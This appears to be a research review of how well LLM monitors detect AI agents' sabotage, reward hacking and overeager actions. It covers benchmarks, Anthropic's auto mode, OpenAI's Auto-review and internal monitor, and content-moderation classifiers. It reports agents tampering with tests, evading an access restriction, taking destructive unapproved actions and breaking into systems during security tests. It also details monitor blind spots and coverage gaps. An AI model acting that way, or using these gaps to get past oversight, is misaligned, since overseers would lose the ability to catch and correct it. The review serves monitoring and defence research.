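*How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* found that monitors often did better when they saw less of the agent's reasoning and actions. It tested them in three settings where agents had to sabotage a task without attracting attention. In its best method, one model picks out relevant excerpts from the trajectory and another scores only those excerpts. With GPT-4.1-mini as the monitor on a set of sabotaged programming tasks, this raised the detection rate by 16.8 percentage points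 over the next-best method. The filtering helped more when monitors had longer reasoning to read.

This doesn't contradict the encoder's result, because Belenky and colleagues deleted all of the agent's reasoning, including any explanation of its plan. Picking excerpts removes routine work but keeps the passages that matter. The agents also differed, since those in *Terminal Wrench* were instructed to cheat and often discussed it openly, while an agent hiding sabotage may write explanations that reassure the reader.

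Extra material can help when it gives the monitor something to compare. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, built a test of 517 coding trajectories covering 54 kinds of cheating. They measured performance as the average of two F1 scores, one for cheating and one for honest work. GPT-5.2 scored 45% when it judged trajectories one at a time, which is very poor, since random guessing would score about 50%. It scored 63% when it judged several together, and cheating was easier to spot when a larger share of the group was honest. The generator was instructed to make the cheating subtle, and GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, but the result shows that general monitors can also miss unfamiliar cheating. Comparing trajectories is also easiest during training, when a model attempts the same task many times,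 whereas a company's engineers usually ask for a change only once.

*No One Monitor Fits All* found that more elaborate procedures, such as debates between models, helped strong monitors more than weak ones like GPT-4o-mini, so they are no substitute for a capable monitor.

### Does the test resemble the training data?

Trained monitors did well in these experiments when the test resembled their training data. The results are much easier to reconcile if we sort them by how close that resemblance was.

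For *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 trajectories of Qwen3-8B solving programming problems under prompts that allowed shortcuts. The test data closely resembled the training data. Their monitor, which combines probes with simple features of the finished files, reached an AUROC of 0.997 on new problems, while the same 8B model scored 0.785 when simply prompted to act as a monitor. The task was easy for anything with suitable training, since a classifier using only 22 features of the files, with no language model, scored 0.985.

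The prompted model's average also combines two very different scores: 0.995 on problems where the agent couldn't edit the tests, and so could cheat only through tricks in the solution itself, and 0.672 on problems where it could edit them. General models can be poor at detecting particular kinds of misbehaviour even when they haven't been narrowly trained.

*AgentDoG* (2026) found that general models clearly beat existing guard models, which are classifiers trained to recognise unsafe text, on agents' trajectories. One guard caught fewer than 10% of the unsafe cases. Most of these guards had been trained on a different format, single prompts or short chats. Training a 4B guard on trajectories closed the gap, with an F1 of 92.7% on one benchmark, compared with 91.8% for GPT-5.2 and 95.3% for Gemini 3 Flash.

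*BraveGuard* (2026) reports the same improvement for agents that operate a computer. Its trained guards beat both general judges and the original guard models. Its 8B guard caught 95.2% of the unsafe trajectories in one test, but its other scores imply that it also flagged about a fifth of the safe ones.

Ferrao and Kumar tested trained monitors on cases less like their training data. They trained Gleipnir, a pair of monitors with 4 and 27 billion parameters, on 7,836 harmful and harmless trajectories. Each monitor learnt to reproduce the probability of harm that Kimi K3, a much larger general model, gave for each trajectory, rather than a yes-or-no label. The monitors are fast because they return a probability without writing any reasoning.

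On six benchmarks not used in training, the 27B Gleipnir monitor scored 0.951, while Claude Opus 4.6, the best general monitor in the comparison, scored 0.942. The measure is like AUROC but counts only false-positive rates up to 20%. The 27B monitor cost 229 times less to run than Opus. Much of its ability came from the general model it was built on, which scored 0.890 before the training. The 4B monitor gained more from training but reached only 0.770.

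Gleipnir had not seen these benchmarks before, but they follow the same design as its training data, in which an agent works on a task for a user and, in the harmful cases, also pursues a secret harmful goal. Ferrao and Kumar then tested the monitors on ordinary cheating, using 124 cheating runs and 1,823 legitimate ones by other agents on programming problems. They set each monitor's alarm threshold to flag 1% of the harmless trajectories in the six benchmarks. With that threshold, the 27B monitor caught 87% of the harmful trajectories in the benchmarks and 28% of the cheating runs. The 4B monitor caught 2% of the cheating runs.

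Over half of the cheating runs came from a single problem, where the agents intended to cheat but still wrote correct programs. The 27B monitor caught 60% of the cheating runs on the remaining problems.

Kimi K3 caught 53% of the cheating runs, nearly twice as many as Gleipnir, the monitor it had taught. This seems to favour general models when the misbehaviour is unfamiliar. But Kimi K3 also flagged 6.0% of the legitimate runs, compared with Gleipnir's 1.1%. If 1% of runs involved cheating, about 8% of Kimi K3's alarms would be correct, compared with about 20% of Gleipnir's. Across a range of thresholds, the two were about equally good at ranking cheating above honest work (0.652 for Kimi K3 and 0.673 for Gleipnir, a difference well within the margin of error). Another general model, GPT-6 Luna, caught only 7% of the cheating runs, so a general model won't necessarily notice cheating.

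Gleipnir and the monitors in *AutoMonitor-Bench* therefore failed in similar ways. When the misbehaviour was of an unfamiliar kind, they missed it more often than they raised false alarms. Operators see false alarms but not misses, so they can easily mistake a monitor that rarely raises an alarm for a good one. A threshold set using familiar kinds of misbehaviour is likely to be too high for new ones.

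Training a probe on some kinds of cheating can help it detect others, though not all equally well. Jiang and colleagues left one kind at a time out of the training data and then tested their main probe on it. The probe still detected hard-coded answers with an AUROC of 0.992. For test tampering, AUROC fell sharply from 0.968 to 0.764, but this was still above the prompted general model's 0.672 on the problems where agents could edit the tests. The probe probably generalised better because its training data still contained plenty of cheating, unlike the collection in *AutoMonitor-Bench*.

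Detection also depends on how the labels define misbehaviour. When the labels counted only cheating that had fooled the visible tests, most detectors ranked attempted test tampering as less suspicious than honest work, because they had learnt to spot successful cheating and most attempts fail.

Generating more synthetic training examples doesn't necessarily expose a monitor to more varied behaviour. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) tuned prompted monitors on synthetic trajectories and found that choosing the best of several prompts worked about as well as much more resource-intensive methods of refining them. One explanation it offers is that the synthetic examples were too narrow, so further tuning fitted the monitors to quirks of those examples.

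A code specialist's most worrying misbehaviour may be of a kind that nobody has labelled yet. An operator can at least estimate the likely loss in detection by repeating Jiang and colleagues' test, leaving out each known kind of misbehaviour in turn. Monitors also need testing in the setting where the agent will work. When the team moved two of their probes unchanged to a different programming environment, one scored 0.917, but the one they had chosen for its results in the original environment scored 0.634.

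## What do AI companies use to watch their coding agents?

Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents and also use them heavily in-house, so they need monitors that work outside a benchmark. Both have mostly chosen general models. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute says it is now typical to have one frontier agent monitor another.

The two companies have published enough to compare three systems. In each system, a general model does one narrow job. The models below are those the companies named when they first described the systems.

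| | Auto mode | Auto-review | Internal monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Agent | Claude Code | Codex | Coding agents used by OpenAI's staff |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 Thinking, on low reasoning | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| What it reads | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and the tool results | The whole session, including the agent's reasoning |
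| When it acts | Before a risky action | Before an action that leaves the sandbox | Within 30 minutes of the session's end |
| Dangerous actions missed | 17% of 52 real ones | About 10% of synthetic ones | Unknown |

### Rules, a quick verdict, then reasoning

By default, Claude Code used to ask users before running a command or changing a file. Auto mode replaces most of these requests with an automatic check, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes in detail. Users approved 93% of the requests when Anthropic first described auto mode and 97% by August 2026, so many had presumably stopped reading them.

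Fixed rules handle the routine actions. The agent can read and search files freely, because that changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project, since version control lets the developer see and undo those edits. Everything else goes to Sonnet 4.6, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. (Anthropic calls this component a classifier, but it is a general model working from a long prompt.)

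Sonnet first answers yes or no in a single token, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, Sonnet gets the same material again with instructions to reason carefully, and its second answer is final.

The monitor's prompt lists more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or turning off logging, followed by a few exceptions. The monitor then decides whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose to do on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. For instance, asking an agent to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise it to delete branches from the shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

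The monitor doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because they could lead it to approve a dangerous action. It doesn't receive the results of tool calls either, since a web page or file may contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate detector scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

Anthropic also tried adding the agent's messages and the tool results, which made the monitor worse on a set of real dangerous actions. The monitor missed the fewest of these actions when it saw only the tool calls, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. This fits the sabotage experiments, in which monitors often did better when they saw less. But a monitor that sees less sometimes can't trace where a detail came from. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the monitor can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or made up its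 name.

### Nine misses out of 52

Anthropic tested the quick verdict by itself and then the full system. The dangerous actions that matter most here are those Anthropic calls "overeager", where the agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve.

| Test | Quick verdict alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
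| Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removed about 810 of 850 false alarms but also let through five or six more of the 52 overeager actions. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, about 17% of the full system's blocks would be correct, compared with 1% for the quick verdict alone.

A miss rate of 17% means that about nine of the 52 actions got through. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. (The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.)

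There are also reasons to think the true rate is higher than 17%. The 52 cases come from sessions where an employee refused the action or it was flagged later, so the set can't include actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the set to tune the quick verdict and compare inputs, so it wasn't a fresh test.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified that a command would delete something or overwrite a project's shared history, but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user had said "Clean up the PR", which doesn't mention overwriting history. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the monitor treated that as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried rewriting the prompt to fix the problem, but every change made the monitor worse overall.

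This is weak evidence that a monitor of harmful actions doesn't need to match the agent's programming skill. There were only about nine misses on real actions. Sonnet 4.6 is also a capable programmer, so the errors don't show how well a monitor that struggled to read the commands would do.

Authorisation is harder to judge when an agent delegates work to a sub-agent. The first agent's instruction looks to the sub-agent like a message from the user, so anything the first agent asks for would seem authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction when the first agent hands over the work, and checks the sub-agent's full list of actions before the results go back to the first agent.

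False alarms do fairly little harm in this design. A blocked agent gets the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the task. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

### Better than people who click "approve"

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with the human approval it replaces. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission request. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

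The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of them. Requiring both to approve each command would therefore have raised the share caught only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The test compares auto mode with inattentive human approval, which is the usual kind. The testers weren't handling their own code or their company's data, and developers working on their own systems might be more careful. A command swapped in at random also has nothing to do with the user's request, which should make it easier for the monitor to spot than a plausible next step that goes too far. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used or how often auto mode blocked harmless ones in the same sessions. It still recommends that people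 check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because these are shares of flagged sessions only, the auto mode figure would be lower if more of its sessions were flagged for trivial reasons, even if auto mode were no safer. Users also chose their own mode, and may have chosen differently for risky work.

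Two outside groups also tested auto mode. One of them, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then changed the monitor, mostly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether the user has unsaved work. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

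Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Those figures include the attacks Anthropic had studied, so the result on the unseen ones is better evidence that the improvement is general. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on ordinary work, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. Anthropic hasn't published how the change affected false alarms.

The other test, by Trajectory Labs, is weak evidence that auto mode is a better monitor than OpenAI's Auto-review, because the latest Claude models left auto mode almost no attacks to catch. Testers planted hostile instructions in material that the agents would read, and made 720 attempts against each model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, whereas 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But even without auto mode, the average success rate against the latest Claude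 models was only 0.09%.

The test is more informative about Auto-review. With no restrictions at all, 19.03% of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, so Auto-review and the sandbox it works with cut the rate by about 69%. (Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time the results came out.)

### Auto-review checks only what leaves the sandbox

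A sandbox is a closed-off part of a computer where an agent can work but can't reach anything outside. OpenAI's Codex runs inside one by default and has to ask before it does anything beyond it, such as downloading a file from the internet. Auto-review sends these requests to a second agent instead of a person. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustration from OpenAI's own use:

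| Out of 10,000 actions | |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, users would have had to answer all 720 requests. The sandbox settles about 93% of the actions without a model having to evaluate them.

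According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, the relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact action that needs approval. It doesn't see the agent's private reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. A company can rewrite the reviewer's policy to suit its own rules.

OpenAI chose GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting for this job. More powerful models were better at recognising risk and working out what the user wanted in the company's tests. OpenAI presumably accepted the weaker performance to limit the cost and delay of reviewing each request while the agent waits.

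Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. Users approve nearly everything, so some of the 0.9% it refused may not have been false alarms. The 0.9% isn't directly comparable with the 0.4% for Anthropic's auto mode, because the two companies count different things. OpenAI's figure is a share of the requests that reach the reviewer, and refusals are about 0.07% of all actions. Anthropic doesn't say whether its 10,000 actions include those that the fixed rules would have let through.

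Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, which covered unintended data transfers, weakened security and changes that can't be undone. It refused 99.3% of attacks by hostile instructions in three serious categories, and 90.2% when deletion and data tampering were included. Trębacz and colleagues think most of the extra misses were too minor to matter. On the hard part of the MonitoringBench benchmark, it refused at least one action in 96.1% of trajectories.

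These numbers look better than auto mode's 17% miss rate, but they come from synthetic cases, which may well be easier. Auto mode itself missed only 5.7% of synthetic data leaks, though some of that gap comes from other differences between leaks and overeager actions. OpenAI used synthetic cases because its own traffic contains few dangerous actions. That is a reasonable way to get enough cases, but it doesn't show how many real ones Auto-review would catch.

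Trębacz and colleagues report that their testers got Auto-review to approve some commands it should have refused. They also say Auto-review isn't meant to protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

Auto-review doesn't check what an agent does inside the sandbox, and auto mode doesn't check edits to a project's own files. An agent that rewrites a failing test or adds a security flaw, even by mistake, would usually pass both, because neither is designed to judge the code. Companies need code review or a different monitor to catch such changes.

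### Reading whole sessions afterwards

OpenAI's third system looks for a wider range of problems in the coding agents its own staff use. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that the system reads each session within 30 minutes of its end and checks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or company rules. It assigns each problem a category and severity level, and people investigate the suspicious cases.

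In March 2026 OpenAI's monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, its strongest model at the time. Some outsiders worried that a model might not report misbehaviour by similar models. The monitor reads the whole session, including the agent's reasoning, so it can detect an intention to cheat even when the agent's actions look normal. It reviews actions only after they happen, so it can't prevent harmful ones, but OpenAI hopes to make it fast enough to do so eventually.

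Over five months the system read tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, and many of those came from OpenAI's own staff testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level. The more typical problem was an agent that tried too hard to finish its task. In one case an agent kept trying to get around an access restriction, partly because its instructions encouraged persistence. OpenAI rewrote the instructions, and similar incidents became less common but didn't stop.

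Fewer than one session in 10,000 led to an alert, but OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure the miss rate on real work. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, and others they hadn't. That is encouraging, though incidents that employees notice are probably easier to catch. The monitor also got a perfect score on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI considers that test easier than real use in several respects.

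Reading an agent's reasoning helps only as long as a monitor can follow it. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening in its tests of new models.

### The monitor has to see the session first

In March, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic escaped monitoring. In October, however, the evaluation group METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), a Reuters report.

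The two figures may not cover the same traffic. OpenAI's March figure was for coding agents, while METR counted agent traffic from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5. Even so, the later figure greatly affects how much the system can catch. If a monitor catches 90% of the misbehaviour in the sessions it reads but reads only 75% of sessions, it catches about 68% overall, assuming the unread sessions are no worse than the rest. A perfect monitor would raise that to 75% at the same coverage, while running the existing monitor on every session would raise it to 90%.

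METR also found several weaknesses that agents could, in principle, have used to avoid oversight. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked the fixes.

Anthropic had a similar coverage problem when it searched old records for cases where its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from sessions that also had internet access, and one of these contained a fourth incident. The break-in happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find the transcripts until August, while preparing material for METR.

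Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Most of the transcripts didn't come from coding sessions with a user, but the case shows that an after-the-fact check can come long after the events it examines.

Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its monitoring and other safeguards keep the risk low. The report covers both the automated monitoring of sessions after they end and the classifiers that block actions inside the company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR assessed this case in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They thought that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic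 had left out of the public version.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They based it only on the internal version of the report, so they didn't test the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the conclusions stayed the same.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic is right and the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. But it based this mainly on the models' still limited abilities, and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. More capable models would therefore weaken METR's main reason for reassurance, even if the monitoring stayed just as good.

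## What does content moderation show about small and general monitors?

The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI don't show how a small trained classifier would have done on the same sessions. The best-measured comparison between small classifiers and general models comes from content moderation, where monitors check what people ask a chatbot and what it answers for harms such as abuse, fraud and help with weapons. Researchers have tested both on this kind of text for years, often with the same public test sets.

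### General models ahead in 2025

In early 2025 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, tested specialised safeguard products for chatbots. Its benchmark, BELLS, contains both open harmful requests and disguised ones, which someone has reworked so that a model is less likely to recognise or refuse them. The team also gave general models a one-sentence instruction to classify each request as harmful or benign. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that the general models beat all the specialised products.

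Two of the products caught none of the undisguised requests in some highly dangerous categories. Most of the products flagged disguised requests regardless of content, including one for a hot chocolate recipe. The overall score didn't count that kind of false alarm, so if anything it overstated how well the specialised products performed.

The team named its conclusion after the "bitter lesson", an older idea in AI research that general methods using more computing power tend to beat methods designed for one problem. On this view, recognising misuse takes general understanding, so a monitor should be a strong general model.

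The evidence was too limited to fully support the conclusion, because the team tested only five or six specialised products. Several of these were built to detect disguised requests, so it isn't surprising that they missed harmful requests that were not disguised. The best of the specialised products was itself an old general model with a long prompt.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's classification of a request disagreed with its own behaviour in about 30% of cases, for example when it answered a request that it classed as harmful. For Mistral Large, the figure was over 50%. This supports using a separate check on requests even when the same model both checks and answers them.

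### Level on plain requests in 2026

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), the successor to BELLS, reached a different conclusion. It compared 33 systems from 17 developers on recall, false-positive rate, speed and cost. It left out Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which outsiders can't run separately. For plain moderation, it used 1,100 harmful requests in eleven categories, 1,000 harmful answers, and 300 harmless examples of each.

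These three systems were among the leaders on both requests and answers. Qwen3Guard is a trained classifier with 8 billion parameters, and the other two are general models:

| | Qwen3Guard 8B | gpt-oss-120b | Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 94.9% | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| Harmless requests flagged | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Harmful answers caught | 95.8% | 94.6% | 96.1% |
| Harmless answers flagged | 0.0% | 0.2% | 6.9% |
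| Time per request | 0.19 s | 0.72 s | 0.43 s |
| Cost per 1,000 requests | $0.13 | $0.06 | $0.03 |

The best trained classifiers and the best general models caught about 93% to 96% of the harmful text, and no difference between a classifier and a general model among them was statistically significant. The typical classifier was about five times as fast as the typical general model. Some of that advantage came from running the classifiers locally, since they were only about three times as fast when both kinds answered over the internet. Cost depended more on how the operator ran a model than on whether it was a classifier or a general model.

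Specialised monitors did better than in 2025, partly because stronger products were tested and each now did only the job it was built for. Llama Guard 4, which performed poorly in 2025, still caught only 70% of harmful requests. General models varied just as much, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 74%, fewer than many of the small classifiers. An operator therefore can't choose well just by whether a monitor is specialised or general.

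Sonnet did much better on answers, catching about 91% of the harmful ones. The gap was widest for privacy, where it caught 49% of harmful requests and 96% of harmful answers. A question about a person can have an innocent purpose, but an answer that gives away private details is easy to recognise. Across all the systems, average recall was higher for answers than for requests in nine of the ten categories in both sets. But the answers may have been unusually blatant, because one language model wrote them all and another removed some of their hedges.

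The test is easier than real moderation because it leaves out borderline cases. Its false-positive rates are also imprecise, since a monitor that raises no false alarms on 300 harmless requests could still have a true rate of up to about 1%. If harmful requests were rare, a 1% rate would make most alarms false.

A monitor tested on AI-written examples may score too high if a related model wrote them. In the first run, Ministral 3B had a clear lead with about 97%, but the team then realised that a related Mistral model had written some of the test requests. After another model paraphrased those requests, Ministral's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. Ministral had apparently picked up on the related model's style. A coding agent and its monitor also often come from the same company, so a good result on the agent's own text may not hold for another agent.

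### Disguised requests and planted instructions

Waibl and colleagues found that general models did clearly better than specialised detectors on disguised requests. They included harmless requests in the same disguises and counted each flag on one as a false positive. The median false-positive rate was 50.4% for specialised detectors and 14.2% for general models. General models also had higher median recall on three of the four datasets.

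The table includes the specialised detector with the highest recall and three pairs of general models, with the older or smaller one first in each pair. The last column is recall minus the false-positive rate:

| Monitor | Disguised harmful requests caught | Disguised harmless requests flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard (specialised) | 95.3% | 81.9% | 13 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% | 75 points |
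| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 12.5% | 74 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 25.6% | 51 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 14.4% | 63 points |
| Ministral 3B | 74.4% | 29.3% | 45 points |
| Ministral 14B | 68.3% | 9.7% | 59 points |

Lakera Guard caught the most harmful requests but also flagged nearly everything else. It seems to have detected the disguise rather than the request inside it. Huang and colleagues' vulnerability classifiers had a similar problem with repaired code.

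This comparison provides little evidence about the trained classifiers that did well on plain requests. Each specialised product was tested only on its main job, so the only specialised products compared here were five detectors built for disguises and planted instructions. Qwen3Guard was not among them. A company selling a disguise detector might also say that the product is meant to flag harmless requests in disguise.

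Newer or larger general models mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more harmful requests. The false-positive rate fell in five of the six pairs that Waibl and colleagues compared, but recall also fell in three of those five. The last column of the table shows that Sonnet 4.6 and Ministral 14B became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, while GPT-5.4 only became slightly less likely to flag requests. In the sixth pair, gpt-oss-120b caught 88% of the disguised requests, compared with 67% for the smaller model, but also raised more false alarms.

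Specialised detectors did best at detecting prompt injections, which are instructions planted in something a model reads, such as a web page. PIGuard caught 92.1% of the injections with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, and Lakera Guard caught 95.6% with a rate of 14.4%. The best general model caught 69.2%.

The general models were at a disadvantage, though, because their prompt asked whether the text was harmful and didn't mention injection. A planted instruction can look harmless even though the user never asked for it. Most of PIGuard's lead also comes from one of the two datasets. It beat the general model with the best overall score by 41 points on that dataset and by 5 on the other. Coding agents read a lot of outside text, so a dedicated injection detector may be worth adding, but the result doesn't show that a general model with a suitable prompt would do worse.

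### Does written reasoning improve a verdict?

Many recent moderation models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tested whether this helps by training the same small Llama model in two ways on 127,465 labelled conversations. One version learnt to write its reasoning and then the verdict, and the other learnt to give only the verdict. Their average F1 scores were almost identical, at 81.35 and 81.42. LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter encoder that gives no reasoning, scored 82.90 and needed about a hundredth of the computation.

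Na also had a reasoning model write its reasoning several times for the same input. The verdict changed in only about 5% of cases, which Na takes as a sign that the model decides first and justifies its verdict afterwards. This is weak evidence on its own, because sound reasoning should also reach the same answer every time. A probe of the model's internal state gives better support, since it measured the same average confidence that the text was harmful, about 0.67, early in the reasoning and at the end.

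Reasoning also made the alarm threshold harder to adjust. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless cases, LeanGuard caught 45% of the harmful ones and the reasoning model only 10%. After reasoning, such a model tends to give scores near one extreme or the other, so they barely distinguish strongly suspicious cases from weakly suspicious ones.

Even LeanGuard's 45% is far below the 95% that leading classifiers reached in BELLS-O, probably mainly because the public test sets Na used were not limited to clear-cut cases. A classifier with a respectable F1 can still miss over half of the harm when an operator allows few false alarms.

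*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) extends the comparison to images. It introduces ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter model that gives a verdict without reasoning, and compares it with a 3-billion-parameter model that reasons. ResponseGuard scored slightly higher on harmful answers (an F1 of 77.3 against 76.6) but lower on harmful requests (75.9 against 78.7), mostly because of images. It took 68 milliseconds per verdict, while the other model took about 10 seconds. The two models differ in more than reasoning, so this is weaker evidence than the Llama experiment.

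Na's explanation is that the evidence of harm is "usually stated in the response itself", so the monitor has little to work out. A fast monitor can also check an answer sentence by sentence as the chatbot writes it. ResponseGuard stopped 95% of harmful answers before they were finished, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. If one answer in a hundred were harmful, only about 3% of the answers it interrupted would be harmful.

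These results concern small models trained to reason about short texts. In Anthropic's auto mode, a reasoning step removed most of the false alarms. This doesn't conflict with the results here, because the auto mode monitor has to weigh a command against the user's earlier messages and a long list of rules. Na expects reasoning to help in this kind of case, where a policy has several steps or the monitor has to look something up.

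### How small can a classifier be?

GLiGuard is an encoder with only 0.3 billion parameters. It reads the text together with a list of possible labels, including 14 kinds of harm, and scores all of the labels at once. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, compared it with six trained classifiers that have between 7 and 27 billion parameters. Its average F1 on harmful requests was 87.7, close to the best score of 89.4. On answers it came second, with 82.7 against 84.1. On short texts it took 26 milliseconds, compared with 426 for an 8-billion-parameter rival. (The researchers work for Fastino Labs, which develops GLiGuard.)

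GLiGuard's second place on answers depends on one of the four test sets, where it scored 84.5 and no other model scored above 70.5. That gap is so large that a difference in scoring may be partly responsible. On the other three sets, GLiGuard averaged 82.1, compared with 88.6 for the overall leader. It did worst on a set designed to include harmless cases that resemble harmful ones, scoring 74.3 against 94.7 for the best classifier. Zaratiana and colleagues want to make it less sensitive to harmless uses of alarming words.

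A separate family of very small encoders has similar limits. Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) report in *GLiNER Guard* that their encoders come close to some much larger classifiers on English requests. But on answers in many languages, their best model scored 58.9, while an 8-billion-parameter classifier scored 79.2. Very small encoders seem good enough for a first check of requests, but they lose accuracy when the wording is a poor guide to the meaning.

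### Harm that takes expertise to recognise

In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value that a lender assigns to an asset to allow for risk. Someone who asks how to hide large haircuts may be asking for help with fraud, but a monitor that doesn't recognise the term could easily let the request through. Moderation is most like code review in cases like this, because all the words are visible but only some readers can tell that something is wrong.

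In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test of 2,275 examples from finance, medicine and law. Widely used moderation services, including OpenAI's, had F1 scores below 1%, probably because their categories of harm don't include bad professional advice. WildGuard, a trained classifier with 7 billion parameters, scored 84.4% on requests and 77.4% on answers. ExpGuard, a classifier of the same size that was also trained on about 20,000 examples from the three fields, scored 93.3% and 92.7%.

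The team then retrained ExpGuard without those specialised examples. Its score on requests fell to 85.3%, about the same as WildGuard's, so the examples account for nearly all of its lead there. Its score on answers fell only to 92.0%, so its lead there must come from something else. This fits the other evidence that harm is easier to see in an answer than in a question.

Choi and colleagues compared ExpGuard only with moderation services and other trained classifiers, so their results don't show that a small specialist beats a general model. Three general models had supplied the labels by voting on each example. Team members with banking experience then checked the finance part and agreed with almost all of the labels, though people who check existing labels tend to agree with them more than people who start afresh. A good general model might therefore have done very well on this test. GPT-4o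 had also written the specialised requests for both training and testing, which probably made the test easier for ExpGuard.

### A settled list of harms

Waibl and colleagues think trained classifiers do well at moderation because the categories of harm are stable. This explanation is persuasive, since a developer whose list of harms hardly changes can collect many examples of each and use the resulting classifier for a long time. Minko and colleagues trained on 467,273 examples, whereas Li and colleagues had only 5,431 vulnerable functions to train their security-flaw detectors.

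The same explanation implies that classifiers should do worse on harms outside their list, and they do. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four trained classifiers and six general models on the same items from seven test sets, which range from abuse to everyday moral wrongs. The classifiers raised fewer false alarms than the general models, but several missed more of the harms that their documentation doesn't cover. Most of the general models were small and old, and some were hardly usable. One flagged 85% of the harmless items, and another missed 54% of the harmful ones.

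General models also do well in areas where trained classifiers are newer. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), which covers text, images and sound, two of the three best monitors were general models with no special training for moderation.

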